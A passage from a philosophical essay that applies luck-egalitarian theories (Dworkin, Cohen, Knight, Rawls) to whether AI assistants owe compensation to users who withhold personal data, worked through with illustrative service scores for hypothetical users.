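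The burden of keeping data private has to be reasonable for the person who bears it. A software engineer with a powerful laptop can install a local model in an evening, but a woman whose partner reads her bank statements may not be able to buy even a cheap second phone without him noticing. The best protection against the 2025 order was a contract that stopped OpenAI from storing anything, which OpenAI offered to business customers.

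Suppose a local model with all of Ana's facts would score 76, compared with 90 for the full service, because the model is weaker. Subtracting 5 points for the remaining danger and 4 for the trouble of running it leaves 67, one point more than the 66 she gets by withholding. On the earlier calculation, 23 points of her loss are still unavoidable and 1 is chosen. If her former partner could get at her laptop and the danger were 15 points, the local model would be worth only 57 and would not count as cover.

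Ben is an engineer and could run the same model with no danger and only 1 point of trouble, for a value of 75. This would also protect him from profiling. If he still prefers the online service with a blank profile, he can't say that he had to let a company study him to get better service.

### Other people's threats and exaggerated fears

Whether a loss is brute luck doesn't depend on who caused it. Luck egalitarians would compensate the owner of a house hit by a meteorite, even though nobody is to blame. A provider may object that it never threatened Ana, and that her former partner, who did, should answer for the harm. That is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't show that her loss isn't brute luck.

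The provider also contributes more to the danger than the objection implies. The 2025 order did not affect data that OpenAI had never stored. A company that chooses to keep chats for years gives a court, a thief or an angry husband more to find, though it has much less control over a man who knows his wife's passcode. The objection is therefore more relevant to how much the provider should pay than to whether Ana chose her loss.

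Another objection is that people exaggerate the danger, and for most users and most routes they probably do. Rakoff's opinion cites more than 800 million weekly users for one leading chatbot. If that is ChatGPT, OpenAI disclosed content to governments from about one account for every 10 million weekly users, or 84 accounts, in six months. Someone with no particular reason to expect an investigation would be foolish to accept much worse service to avoid that risk.

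But an average over all users is a poor guide to Ana's situation, because her former partner is already looking for her. An average service gap is likewise a poor guide to what happens to the few people who need an unusual answer. The published totals also leave out police searches of homes like Heppner's and people whose partners read their phones.

She can also overestimate the danger and still be right to withhold. Suppose she would lose 5,000 points from an attack, on the scale used for service, and gain 24 from disclosing. Withholding is then better whenever the chance that disclosure leads to an attack is above 0.48%, or about 1 in 200. If she believes the chance is 1 in 20 and it is really 1 in 150, her estimate is more than seven times too high, but she is still right to withhold. If it is really 1 in 10,000, she is giving up 24 points to avoid an average loss of half a point.

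## What a free choice to withhold can justify

Ben faces none of these dangers. If he filled in his profile, he would regain 23 of the 24 points he loses, but he would rather not. If a free choice can ever justify worse service, it should in his case.

### Paying for what others give up

Dworkin let gamblers bear their losses because he thought people should pay the price of the lives they choose, "measured in what others give up in order that they can do so" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains that what a bidder pays depends on how much other people want the same thing. Someone who wants a plot by the sea pays more than someone who is happy inland, because more people want the seaside plot and have to go without it.

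Suppose the provider could raise Ben's score from 66 to 90 without his data, but only by paying experts $30 a month to check the answers he gets. If Ben paid the usual subscription, other users would have to cover the $30 so that he could keep his address to himself, when he could have had the same service at no extra cost by typing it in.

Knight (2012), in *Distributive Luck*, borrows an example of this unfairness from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. Two people have the same abilities and start with the same resources. One plays tennis all day, while the other works at gardening and ends up richer. If the state evens out their incomes, it takes money from the gardener to support the tennis player's leisure.

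Philosophers often discuss this as the problem of "expensive tastes". Dworkin's example is Louis, who needs plovers' eggs and old claret to be as content as other people are on ordinary food. A state that wanted everyone to be equally satisfied would have to give Louis extra money, but Dworkin thinks Louis has no claim to it. Ben's case looks similar, because he also needs more resources than other users to reach the same level.

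### Tastes that people didn't choose

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, would also turn Louis down, but only because Louis deliberately trained himself to like these things. He contrasts Louis with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Paul's neighbour Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, perhaps because it is popular enough for manufacturers to make the equipment in bulk. Dworkin wouldn't help Paul, because Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul hates fishing and can't help hating it.

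Ben may be more like Paul than like Louis. Few people decide to be upset by being watched. Perhaps Ben's grandparents lived under a secret police force and he grew up hearing their stories, or perhaps he has always found being watched creepy. How much he loses because of his dislike also depends on what other people like, as with photography. If most users left their profiles blank, developers would work harder to serve such users well, and Ben would lose less.

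People can also choose a taste without choosing how expensive it will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who takes up driving for pleasure when she can reasonably expect petrol to stay cheap. If the price then rises sharply, she has what the entry calls "bad price luck". She is responsible for liking to drive, but not for how much it now costs her. Similarly, someone who resolved in 1995 never to give companies her personal details may have lost only a few loyalty-card discounts. If the same habit now deprives her of a quarter of the value of an AI assistant, she could hardly have foreseen that loss.

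Someone who adopts the habit of withholding data today, after reading a clear notice that it will lead to worse service, has a weaker complaint. For Cohen, the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result.

Cohen also asks whether a person could overcome the disadvantage now. If so, they can ask for help doing so, but they can't expect compensation for leaving the disadvantage in place unless that would be cheaper than helping. Ben could run a model on his own computer and get service worth 75 to him. By this reasoning, he might ask for help with the cost of setting it up, but he couldn't refuse to set it up and then ask to be compensated for the difference.

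### Costs that belong to a commitment

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon raised a difficulty for views like Cohen's. Some people's religion makes them feel guilty, and the guilt makes their lives worse. Most believers acquire their religion as they acquire their first language, without choosing it. If egalitarians should compensate people for every unchosen disadvantage, they should compensate these believers for their guilt, which seems odd when the believers think they ought to feel guilty.

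In response, Cohen changed his rule so that egalitarians should compensate people for a disadvantage only if they didn't choose it and *would* choose to be rid of it. A believer would not choose to be rid of his guilt, because feeling it is part of what he believes in. Cohen concludes that a disadvantage isn't bad luck when it is "so intrinsically connected" with a commitment that the person wouldn't want to be without that disadvantage.

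Most costs of a commitment are not part of what makes it valuable. People who love the composer Alban Berg may find his music expensive to hear, but the expense is no part of what makes it good, so they can campaign for a subsidised concert hall without betraying their taste. A believer whose religion requires a monument can likewise ask for help paying for it, unless the religion requires the monument *because* it is expensive.

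Ben's loss looks more like the price of concert tickets than like religious guilt. He would gladly accept 90 points of service without being profiled. The block on file uploads and the short answers he gets because the assistant classifies him as a casual user are unrelated to what he values about privacy. Even the loss from missing data is only loosely connected to his commitment, since a model on his own computer could use his address without any company seeing it.

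Suppose another user dislikes the idea of any machine knowing him, wherever it runs, and would turn down tailored answers even if they were perfectly private. He wants the same advice as everybody else, so on Cohen's amended rule he has suffered no bad luck.

According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009), Cohen later came to believe that people can have a claim to compensation even for an expensive taste they chose, if it rests on a judgement about what is valuable. He thought it unreasonable to expect people not to develop such tastes. Ben might qualify if he is convinced that free people shouldn't let companies keep files on them, even if he argued himself into that view, but he would not if he merely enjoys being mysterious and cultivated the habit.

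This makes Ben's claim depend heavily on what he happens to believe. Scanlon, whom Cohen quotes at length, thinks what others owe a person depends on what the person's interest is, not on how much the person cares about it. A man might be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is weaker than a claim to help with food would be.

Privacy could fall on either side of that comparison. Nearly everyone wants to keep some things from strangers, usually including their medical history. Wanting to keep one's taste in restaurants from an assistant is more like wanting to build the monument. On Scanlon's approach, Ben would have a stronger claim to decent medical advice than to good restaurant tips if he withheld the relevant data, even if he minded both disclosures equally.

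### Who decides what withholding costs

Suppose a man chooses to park illegally, and signs make the penalty clear. The city can either fine him $50 or crush his car. We can't tell which penalty is fair from the fact that he chose to park there.

In *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice*, Olsaretti (2009) argues that any theory of justice needs a "principle of stakes", an account of what consequences people's choices should have. Without one, judgements about who is responsible for what are arbitrary. She also thinks the principles that egalitarians seem to take for granted are implausible. Elford points out that an egalitarian can reject a bad principle of stakes and still hold people responsible for their choices, since a better principle may be available.

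Some of Ben's loss follows from the missing data and is hard to change. But the provider decides whether a blank profile blocks file uploads and can change how the assistant responds to a refusal. If the provider defends these losses by saying that Ben chose them, it assumes that it was entitled to attach them to his choice. It could halve his message limit and defend that in the same way.

Different principles of stakes give very different results for Ben's 24 points, of which 12 come from missing data, 8 from inference from silence and 4 from the imposed limit:

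| What Ben should bear | How much of his loss this justifies |
|---|---|
| Whatever the provider attaches to withholding | All 24 points, and any further loss the provider adds |
| Whatever a clear notice told him to expect | 12 points if the notice mentions only missing data, 24 if it mentions everything |
| Whatever it would cost other people to spare him | At most 12 points, if removing the limit and the inference costs other people nothing |

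The last row, Dworkin's price, suits the argument about Ben better than the others do, because that argument was that other users shouldn't have to fund his privacy. Letting him upload a file costs no more than letting someone who shares data do it. Giving him short answers may save a little computing, but he pays the same subscription as everyone else, and nobody else gets a better answer because his is worse. He should therefore bear the loss from missing data only to the extent that making up for that loss would be expensive.

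Silence does sometimes cost other people money. The insurer in the earlier example lost money when it drew no conclusions from silence, and under Dworkin's price it could charge the silent customers something for that loss. But it would have to show what their silence cost. It couldn't simply say that by keeping quiet they had agreed to let it assume the worst.

The case for an age limit likewise depends on how well it protects children. If it doesn't protect them, adults' choice to withhold their IDs can't justify the limit.

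### Living off other people's data

Ben might also disadvantage others in another way. Developers improve their assistants by learning from users, so Ben benefits from other people's data without contributing his own. If everyone withheld their data, everyone's service would be worse, so other users could reasonably call him a free rider.

In *Personalization and Privacy Choice*, Rhodes and Zhou (2025) describe a model by Chen (2025) in which data brings a firm revenue and improves its product. In that model, the firm has more reason to invest in quality when more people share, so people who share nothing benefit too.

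The charge of free riding doesn't fit Ben very well. A provider can personalise its service without training on profiles, and if it does, Ben's blank profile deprives other users of nothing. Data is also "non-rival", which means that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, whereas a free rider on a bus takes up a seat. And if failing to contribute were enough to justify worse service, Ana would deserve it as much as Ben, since she contributes no more than he does.

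Sharing can also harm people who don't share. Rhodes and Zhou offer a general way to tell whether too many or too few people are sharing. Let σ be the fraction of consumers who share their data. Vₛ(σ) is what a sharer can expect to gain from the market and Vₐ(σ) is what an anonymous consumer can expect. Each person also has her own cost of sharing, τ, such as worry about leaks. She shares if:

Vₛ(σ) − τ ≥ Vₐ(σ)

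She compares only her own results. If one more person shares who was exactly undecided, that person neither gains nor loses, so the effect on consumers as a group comes entirely from what happens to the others:

effect on consumers = σ × V′ₛ(σ) + (1 − σ) × V′ₐ(σ)

V′ is the rate at which each group's benefit changes as more people share. Too few people share if both rates are positive, as they can be when data improves the product, and too many share if both are negative. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, and one of them would gain $5 by sharing but raise the price for each of the other 999 by a cent. She shares, which leaves the customers as a group $4.99 worse off.

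Rhodes and Zhou argue that the harmful case is common, and they give three ways in which it can arise:

- A platform recommends the best product to people who share their data. These people stop comparing alternatives, so firms can raise prices, and customers who didn't share pay the higher prices too.
- Firms charge anonymous customers a list price and offer sharers personal discounts. As more people share, firms lose fewer sales by raising the list price, so they raise it.
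- A firm designs products for individual sharers. To make them pay more for these products, it makes its standard product worse.

The last case is closest to an AI assistant. A provider that wants people to value its personalised service has a reason to neglect the version that people like Ben use. Part of what looks like a natural effect of withholding data would then come from other people's sharing and the provider's response to it.

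In the model, people decide whether to share data before they know what they will want to buy, so firms can't infer their preferences from a refusal. None of these harms depends on such an inference. Some of the usual remedies, such as more competition or better data security, can also leave consumers worse off overall because they can encourage more people to share. Rhodes and Zhou still find that consumers are often better off with a right to hide their data than if firms had all of it.

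Other models show how one person's data can expose another. *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) describes a market where some consumers can't easily resist tempting products that are bad for them. Sharing data helps all consumers find things they want, but it also helps sellers of these products find the people who will give in. Consumers with strong willpower always share. The most tempted opt out, but that can't fully protect them, because each person who shares helps firms infer what others are like. If the temptation is fairly mild and everyone else shares, opting out protects them so little that they share as well.

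Liu and colleagues fitted the model to figures from online shopping and found three stable outcomes with different amounts of data sharing. Total welfare was 16.6% higher when everyone shared than when the fewest people did, but the gap between strong-willed and tempted consumers was 11.3% wider. In a version where firms used the data to improve their products over time, letting people opt out narrowed the gap by 13.8% compared with full sharing but lowered total welfare by 15.5%. The model assumes that people know their own weaknesses when they decide about their data, though many don't. The results also depend on how severe the temptation is.

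These figures give some support to each side. More sharing made consumers better off in total, as the free-rider argument would predict, but it left the most vulnerable worse off. The figures come from models of shops and advertising, and nobody has measured whether the same holds for AI assistants. If a provider wants to give Ben worse service because he benefits from other people's data, it should also have to account for the harm that sharing does to people like him.

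### Withholding to protect someone else

Suppose a journalist asks an AI assistant to help her understand a leaked document but leaves out everything that could identify her source, so she gets worse answers. Disclosing those details would not endanger the journalist herself, so the calculation that split Ana's and Ben's losses would attribute her whole loss to choice.

She is like the man in Colburn's example who ruins his watch while saving a baby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another rescuer, who has a duty to save someone from a burning house and does so, knowing that he may get burned. His burns are expensive to treat. On Dworkin's definition this is bad option luck, yet leaving him to pay seems in some way unjust. The same seems true if the fire was so dangerous that nobody could have blamed him for staying outside.

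One explanation is that the rescuer didn't create the harm. Somebody was going to suffer, and he took some of the suffering on himself. Similarly, the journalist accepts worse answers so that her source doesn't face the danger of exposure. A tennis player who would rather play than work is different, because nobody else would have been worse off if he had worked. Eyal argues more generally in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* that a disadvantage can remain unjust even if the person freely chose to risk it.

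The same encyclopedia entry describes someone who refuses to exploit a partner, then finds that the partner has no such scruples. The same can happen with data. Suppose two friends have told each other secrets, and either could get better advice by uploading their messages to an assistant. One holds back to protect her friend, but the friend uploads everything. The first woman now has worse advice and less privacy. She knew this could happen, so her loss is option luck by Dworkin's definition, but she has an obvious grievance.

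Ben doesn't have much of a claim as a rescuer. If sharing data harms other consumers, as in Rhodes and Zhou's model, his refusal helps them, but only slightly, because one user's data makes very little difference. His reason for withholding is also that he dislikes being profiled. The journalist's claim is much stronger because her silence protects a particular person from serious harm.

### Harshness and the service floor

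Leaving people with the results of their choices can be brutal. In *Distributive Luck*, Knight imagines Tony, who loses his job because he keeps turning up late. A luck egalitarian who blames Tony's choices might cut his benefits to subsistence level or stop them altogether. Knight notes that some critics, including Elizabeth Anderson in her 1999 attack on luck egalitarianism, can't see how the view could justify giving people like Tony any help. This is known as the harshness objection. Knight thinks luck egalitarians can justify some help.

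The economist Marc Fleurbaey describes a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, knowing the risk, and is badly hurt in a crash. Fleurbaey believes justice requires other people to help the motorcyclist. Gamblers may end up poorer than people who play safe, but nobody should end up in a terrible state, even through their own choices. The philosopher Shlomi Segall has also defended helping imprudent people.

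For an AI service, this supports a service floor, a level of service owed to everyone, whatever they disclose and for whatever reason. Suppose Ben, who has never told the assistant about his heart condition, asks what to do about a pain in his chest. His choice not to share his medical history wouldn't justify an answer that failed to tell him to get urgent help, although a choice not to share his location would justify recommending a restaurant on the wrong side of town.

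Safety needs its own minimum score, because a minimum average score wouldn't protect Ben properly. If the minimum average were 70, a provider could raise Ben from 66 by giving him livelier travel tips and leaving the medical advice as it was. A safety minimum may be easy to provide, since Litvak and Liu's checklist made advice less harmful without any facts about the user. A minimum also means people don't have to explain why they withheld data, which matters to those who find such questions demeaning.

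Dworkin's supporters can reply that someone should help the motorcyclist, but only as an act of charity, because it is unfair to make careful people pay for his fun. The distinction matters in practice because a provider can withdraw charity when money is short, but must keep paying for safe advice if Ben has a right to it. The unfairness also depends on how much the help costs. A helmetless rider can need years of expensive care, while a sentence telling everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance costs almost nothing.

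Peter Vallentyne takes a position between these two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that justice usually permits a society to compensate people for bad option luck but doesn't require it. A state may tax lucky gamblers to help unlucky ones, as long as it announces the scheme before anyone gambles. The winners then can't complain, because they knew the rules. A provider could similarly announce that part of every subscription pays for better service to people who withhold data.

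Such a scheme becomes required if it passes Vallentyne's test of making people's opportunities at the start of life more valuable. It may pass if people strongly dislike risk and the scheme takes little from each person. Suppose one person in ten will at some point withhold her data, and a fund could then raise her service by 10 points. At the start, the fund is worth an average of 1 point to each person. If it takes half a point from everyone, it improves everyone's prospects at the start. If it takes 2 points, people are worse off on average, and only a strong fear of ending up with bad service could justify it.

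### Sharing out bad luck

Knight, in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, argues that people are due the *expected* results of their choices, not the actual results of their gambles. He compares two women who lose their homes. Stephanie bought shares in solid companies, with a 1% chance that the investment would leave her homeless, and the market collapsed. Fiona poured flammable liquid over her house and set fire to it, with a 99% chance of the same result. Standard luck egalitarianism gives neither of them a claim to compensation. Knight thinks Stephanie's claim is much stronger, because her choice was far less likely to leave her homeless. Knight's view is called all-luck egalitarianism because it would correct for option luck as well as brute luck.

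Knight's main argument concerns gambles that any sensible person would take. Two people, Lucky and Unlucky, can each have 100 units for certain, or a gamble with a 95% chance of 200 and a 5% chance of 100. They can't lose by gambling, so both gamble. Lucky gets 200 and Unlucky gets 100. Dworkin allowed gamblers to end up unequal because some people take risks that others decline, and because sharing out the winnings would spoil the lives of people who enjoy risk. But Lucky and Unlucky made the same choice, and even a very timid person would have made it. Knight concludes that Dworkin's reasons for correcting brute luck apply here too, and goes on to argue for correcting option luck in general.

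This makes no difference to most of Ben's loss. If he knew he would lose 24 points by withholding, he got what he expected, much as Fiona did. All-luck egalitarianism entitles him to no compensation for that, though it doesn't settle whether the provider should have attached such a large loss to his choice.

All-luck egalitarianism matters more for rare disasters. Suppose 1,000 people withhold their medical histories, and each knows she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting advice that does her 6,000 points of harm. Each has an expected loss of 6 points. Suppose one of them gets the bad advice. A standard luck egalitarian would leave her to bear all 6,000 points, although the other 999 took the same risk. An all-luck egalitarian would have each of the 1,000 bear 6 points.

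People who withhold data also differ from casino gamblers, because they want privacy and get no thrill from risking bad advice. Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Expected Value* discusses "quasi-gamblers", who would prefer the average result of a gamble to the gamble itself. Several philosophers find the case for sharing losses stronger for such people, because sharing doesn't deprive them of a risk they wanted.

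Knight thinks the whole community should share the losses, not only the people who took the risk. If three of the 1,000 withholders got the bad advice, the total harm would be 18,000 points. The withholders would still bear 6 points each, and everyone, including sharers, would help cover the other 12,000. One of his reasons is that there is no good way to decide whose gambles are similar enough to group together, such as whether skiers should share the losses of mountaineers. A provider would have the same trouble deciding whether people who withhold their addresses should share the losses of people who withhold their allergies.

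For Knight, the expected result is what the available evidence gave a person reason to expect. If everything the provider published pointed to a score of 78 for users with blank profiles, Ben is due 78, even if he was sure he would get 85.

Knight accepts that, on his view, a society should either ban gambling and similar practices or undo their effects afterwards. If withholding one's medical history is a gamble, banning it means forcing people to disclose. Knight is concerned only with what equality requires, so he can allow other values to rule out a ban. Someone who accepts his argument about luck, but also thinks people should be allowed to keep their illnesses private, would have to permit withholding and share out the losses later.

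## Whether an AI that weighs everyone's interests equally should compensate

Knight would let people withhold their medical histories and would share out the losses later. An equal-interests AI, whose only aim is to secure every individual's interests equally, would have to decide whether to do this for Ana, Ben and Cara. Its answer depends on whether "equally" refers to the weight it gives their interests, the benefit they end up with or the opportunities they have.

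### Equal weight, equal benefit and equal opportunity

Weighing interests equally means counting a benefit to Ana as much as a benefit of the same size to anyone else. In *Equality for Animals?*, the philosopher Peter Singer calls this "the principle of equal consideration of interests" and argues that it covers animals as well as people. The principle doesn't require equal treatment, because the greater suffering comes first when interests conflict, according to Oxford University Press's summary of Singer's view. A nurse with two doses of painkiller may therefore give both to the patient in agony.

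Weighing everyone's interests equally doesn't guarantee equal results. If an extra hour of work could gain 2 points for Ana, who withholds her data, or 5 for someone who shares theirs, the AI should spend it on the person who shares, even though that person already gets better service.

Equal expected benefit means that the AI brings everyone to the same average level of service, after subtracting any harm from disclosing. If Ana is below that level, the AI must raise her to it, whatever her reason for withholding and however great the burden.

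Equal opportunity for benefit means that everyone's best option is equally good, whether or not they choose it. Vallentyne describes how egalitarians moved towards this idea after first favouring equal outcomes. Under Dworkin's influence, many came to favour evening out brute luck, and Vallentyne himself prefers equal opportunities at the start of life. An assistant meets its users much later, so it can only try to even out the options they have now.

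### Losses that benefit nobody

On all three readings, the AI should start by removing any loss that it can remove at no cost to anyone.

*Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2024) offers a way to find such losses. It treats alignment as a relationship between the AI, the user, the developer and society, and lists ways it can go wrong. A system may disproportionately favour the developer at the user's expense, as it would if file uploads were blocked only to push Ben into filling in his profile. It may also harm the user without benefiting anyone, as when Ben gets short answers because the assistant takes him for a casual user. An age limit that restricts adults more than it needs to would favour society at the user's expense.

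Gabriel and Keeling also consider a system that favours users over its developer, for instance through strong privacy protections. They think it might fail commercially without being misaligned. So a provider can't morally defend its limits just by pointing to the profit it would lose by lifting them.

Suppose the provider lifts the block on uploads and stops drawing inferences from silence. The service for withholders rises from 66 to 78, and the earlier split between unavoidable and chosen losses changes:

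| | Unavoidable loss at 66 | Chosen loss at 66 | Unavoidable loss at 78 | Chosen loss at 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Cara | 15 | 9 | 12 | 0 |

Cara's result is the surprising one, because she went from partly choosing her loss to not choosing it at all, though neither she nor her employer changed. Disclosing is still worth 75 to her, but the provider's change to its service raised the value of withholding from 66 to 78, so withholding is now her best option.

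If a provider cut the service for withholders to 30, Ana would do better by disclosing, which is worth 40 to her even with the danger. If she still withheld, the calculation would count 10 of her 60 lost points as chosen. A provider could therefore make forced withholding count partly as a choice just by making the service for withholders bad enough. It must justify that service before it can appeal to what withholders chose.

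### Who gets the remaining 12 points

The 12 points that remain are information loss, and making up for them takes computing power or experts' time that could have gone to other users. Singer was writing about animals, and Gabriel and Keeling about alignment in general, so using their principles to set compensation for withholders is an extension of their views. On each reading, the AI would aim to restore these amounts:

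| Reading | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, if restoring a point costs others half a point | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Equal weight, if restoring a point costs others three points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal expected benefit | up to 12 | up to 12 | up to 12 |
| Equal opportunity | 12 | 1 | 12 |

An AI that weighs everyone's interests equally would decide whether to compensate based only on how much that would burden other people, whatever the reason for withholding data. Ben's interest in a good answer counts as much as Ana's. The AI might ask him to disclose first, since that would put no burden on other people, but his refusal shows that he minds being profiled more than he minds losing 11 points, and that dislike also counts as an interest.

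Equal expected benefit also requires treating Ben like Ana. The amounts are "up to 12" because the compensation lowers the benefit to sharers, so everyone ends up at the same level, slightly below 90.

Only equal opportunity treats Ben differently from Ana and Cara. Ben already has an option worth 89, so he is 1 point short of 90, while the best option for Ana and Cara is worth 78. But this difference depends on whether Ben's dislike of being profiled lowers the value of disclosure. If he can't help hating it, as Paul couldn't help hating fishing in Cohen's example, then disclosure is worth less than 89 to him. His best option is then also worth 78, and the AI owes him 12 points.

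Equal weight seems too weak for an AI that is supposed to *secure* everyone's interests equally. Ana could stay at 78 for life only because helping her would take too much from other users. Equal expected benefit makes other users lose points to accommodate a preference that Ben could give up with little practical difficulty. Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but it sets no limit on how much other users can lose. Taken literally, it would have them give up 36 points to restore 12 of Ana's.

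*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that applies the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to AI, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If unavoidable loss measures the strength of a claim and the AI has 10 points of help to give, Ana and Cara get 4.8 each and Ben gets 0.4. The talk also defends some randomness in such decisions. If the only help available is one appointment with an expert, a weighted lottery could give Ana and Cara a 48% chance each and Ben 4%.

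This divides a budget but doesn't determine how large it should be. According to the University of Oxford's summary, Gabriel and Keeling's 2025 account holds that AI should follow principles that result from fair processes and meet a standard of public justification. Dworkin designed a procedure for disability and talent that could also be used here.

### Hypothetical insurance

Ana can't buy insurance against a danger she is already in. To solve this, Dworkin asked what insurance people would have bought beforehand if they all had the same amount of money and the same chance of ending up disadvantaged. He held that society owes that cover to those who turn out to need it, and that everyone should pay the premium, normally through taxes.

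The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Dworkin's imagined insurance market is meant to neutralise the effects of unequal talents but not those of different ambitions. People in this market don't know how lucky they will be, but they do know what they want from life. Ben therefore already knows that he dislikes being profiled, so he has no risk to insure against.

Suppose 5% of people can't disclose safely and each of them loses 12 points. The premium that everyone must pay for full cover is:

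premium = 0.05 × 12 × cost to others of restoring one point

If restoring a point costs others one point, the premium is 0.6. If it costs them three, the premium is 1.8. Assuming that everyone else can disclose without any risk, people end up with these scores:

| | Can disclose safely | Can't disclose safely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 90 | 78 | 89.4 |
| Full cover, one point costs one | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
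| Full cover, one point costs three | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

If the provider had kept its limits and inferences, Ana would lose 24 points, and insuring people like her would take twice as many points, 1.2 or 3.6. Removing the limits and inferences takes fewer points than insuring people against the losses they cause.

The 5% is invented, and the result depends on it. If a third of all people couldn't disclose safely and it took three points to restore each lost point, the premium would be 12 points. Everyone would then end up at 78, which is what Ana gets without insurance.

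### What people would buy

At 0.6 points, anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would buy full cover, since it removes the chance of ending up with 78 without lowering the average.

At 1.8 points, full cover lowers the average by 1.2. Each point of cover costs 0.15 whatever happens and pays out 1 if the buyer is unlucky. She has a 5% chance of gaining 0.85 and a 95% chance of losing 0.15. If w is how much more a point matters to her at 78 than at 90, the cover is worth buying when:

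0.05 × 0.85 × w > 0.95 × 0.15

This holds when w is above about 3.4, which seems implausibly high for restaurant tips and holiday plans. A score of 78 is noticeably worse than 90 but not disastrous, and few people would give up so much good service to avoid it.

The 12 points may not all be of the same kind, though. Suppose 4 of them come from unsafe advice about medicines or missed legal deadlines, and the other 8 from bland advice. Many people would think a point of safety is worth far more than 3.4 points of better restaurant tips. Insuring only the 4 would take 0.05 × 4 × 3, or 0.6 points, from each person. So people would plausibly insure Ana's whole loss if compensation took few points from them, and only the dangerous part if it took many. The service floor would already give everyone, including Ana, some of that protection.

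There is little evidence about what people would buy. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants who had shared their data bid more for the no-leak label than it could be worth, which suggests that some people overpay for security. But the participants were protecting only a few coins, and people's choices in real insurance markets also depend on their income and how well they understand the risk. Dworkin assumes in his question that everyone has equal money because income affects what people buy.

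*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) describes a related proposal by Gabriel, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. People would choose principles for AI without knowing their own circumstances. Unlike the buyers in Dworkin's market, they wouldn't know their tastes either, so they might also want protection against turning out to be like Ben.

Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the difference principle, under which a society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. If the principle applies directly to people's scores, it supports full cover even though sharers would lose more, because Ana would get 88.2 instead of 78. Dworkin's buyers would probably insure only the 4 points of safety. Their answer seems better for a restaurant recommendation, where sharers would give up three points of convenience for each one restored.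 It would seem much less attractive if people like Ana got dreadful service overall.

### Why sharers should pay

Sharers did nothing to endanger Ana, so they may ask why they should give up anything for her. Rawls's argument about talent suggests an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared people's starting positions to the results of a lottery and thought the winners may gain from their luck only on terms that also help the losers. Being able to type in one's address without fear is also good luck. A sharer's 90 points depend on the system's work and her willingness to disclose, but also on nobody hunting for her.

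That supports a modest reduction in other users' answer quality, but not necessarily the same reduction for everyone. The philosopher Richard Arneson has defended a version of prioritarianism in which a benefit matters more the worse a person's prospects are over her whole life, and the more she deserves it. A film star who hides her address from a stalker may get worse answers than a cleaner who shares everything, and still have a much better life. A flat reduction of 0.6 points would make the cleaner's answers worse to improve the film star's. A provider could avoid some of this by making the reduction larger on its expensive plans.

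### Weaker reasons to share

If the provider raised the service for all withholders to 90, Ben would keep withholding, since disclosure is worth only 89 to him. Sharers with any worry about leaks would start withholding too. If everyone withheld and restoring each point still used up three, compensation would use up 36 points per person. Everyone would be left with 54, compared with 78 without compensation.

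Insurers deal with this problem, which they call moral hazard, by making customers bear part of each loss. A provider could similarly restore 8 of the 12 points that withholders lose, so that they get 86. Anyone who expects less than 4 points of harm from disclosure would still do better by sharing.

That doesn't solve the problem of people like Ben. Suppose another 20% of users withhold data because they dislike profiling, and the provider can't distinguish them from the 5% who are in danger. If each point restored takes three points away elsewhere, restoring 8 points for the 5% takes 1.2 points from everyone. Restoring 8 points for the whole 25% takes 6, which hardly anybody would accept. The provider would have to choose kinds of help that take less from everyone, or kinds that Ben doesn't want.

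Less sharing isn't always bad. After the provider improved its service, Cara no longer had a reason to disclose, because withholding was now worth 3 points more to her. The old service had pressured her to risk her job. In Rhodes and Zhou's models, sharing can also harm other consumers by raising the prices they pay. A provider that objects to compensation because it discourages sharing should therefore show that the sharing it would lose benefits other users.

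### Levelling down

The easiest way to make everyone equal is to ignore all profiles. Sharers would fall from 90 to 78 and Ana would stay at 78, so the gap would disappear without helping anyone. Philosophers call this problem with equality the levelling-down objection. It applies to equal opportunity as well as to equal expected benefit, because if disclosing no longer improved the service, nobody's best option would be better than Ana's.

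Giving everyone's interests equal weight never has this result, because sharers' losses count and no one's gains offset them. Vallentyne suggests another way to avoid it. He distinguishes fairness, which gives equal benefits to people with equal claims, from the part of justice that concerns whether claims are fully met. Ignoring every profile might be fair in his sense, but sharers would get less of the good service they had a claim to, and Ana would get no more.

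Prioritarians avoid the problem by giving extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, without caring about the gap itself. They have a reason to raise Ana's score but none to lower anyone else's for its own sake. If restoring one of her points meant sharers lost three, prioritarians would accept that only if a point for her counts more than three times as much as a point for sharers. Gabriel's demand that AI give particular attention to the worst-off is also about how people like Ana fare, and ignoring every profile would not improve that.

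However, giving sharers worse service can sometimes help withholders. Gabriel and Keeling mention users who might use an assistant to outcompete people without one for jobs or public services. If Ana and a sharer apply for the same flat, the sharer's better letter makes Ana more likely to be refused. An AI that weighs their interests equally would have some reason not to give the sharer that advantage. That reason doesn't apply to good medical advice, because the sharer's recovery doesn't make Ana sicker.

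### Compensating for a loss of unknown size

The size of Ana's loss depends on facts the AI doesn't have. It could compensate everyone who withholds data for the average loss, but that can be far from what each person lost. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with the same question, if everyone received the average of 10 points, the 900 who lost nothing would get 10 too many and the other 100 would get 90 too few.

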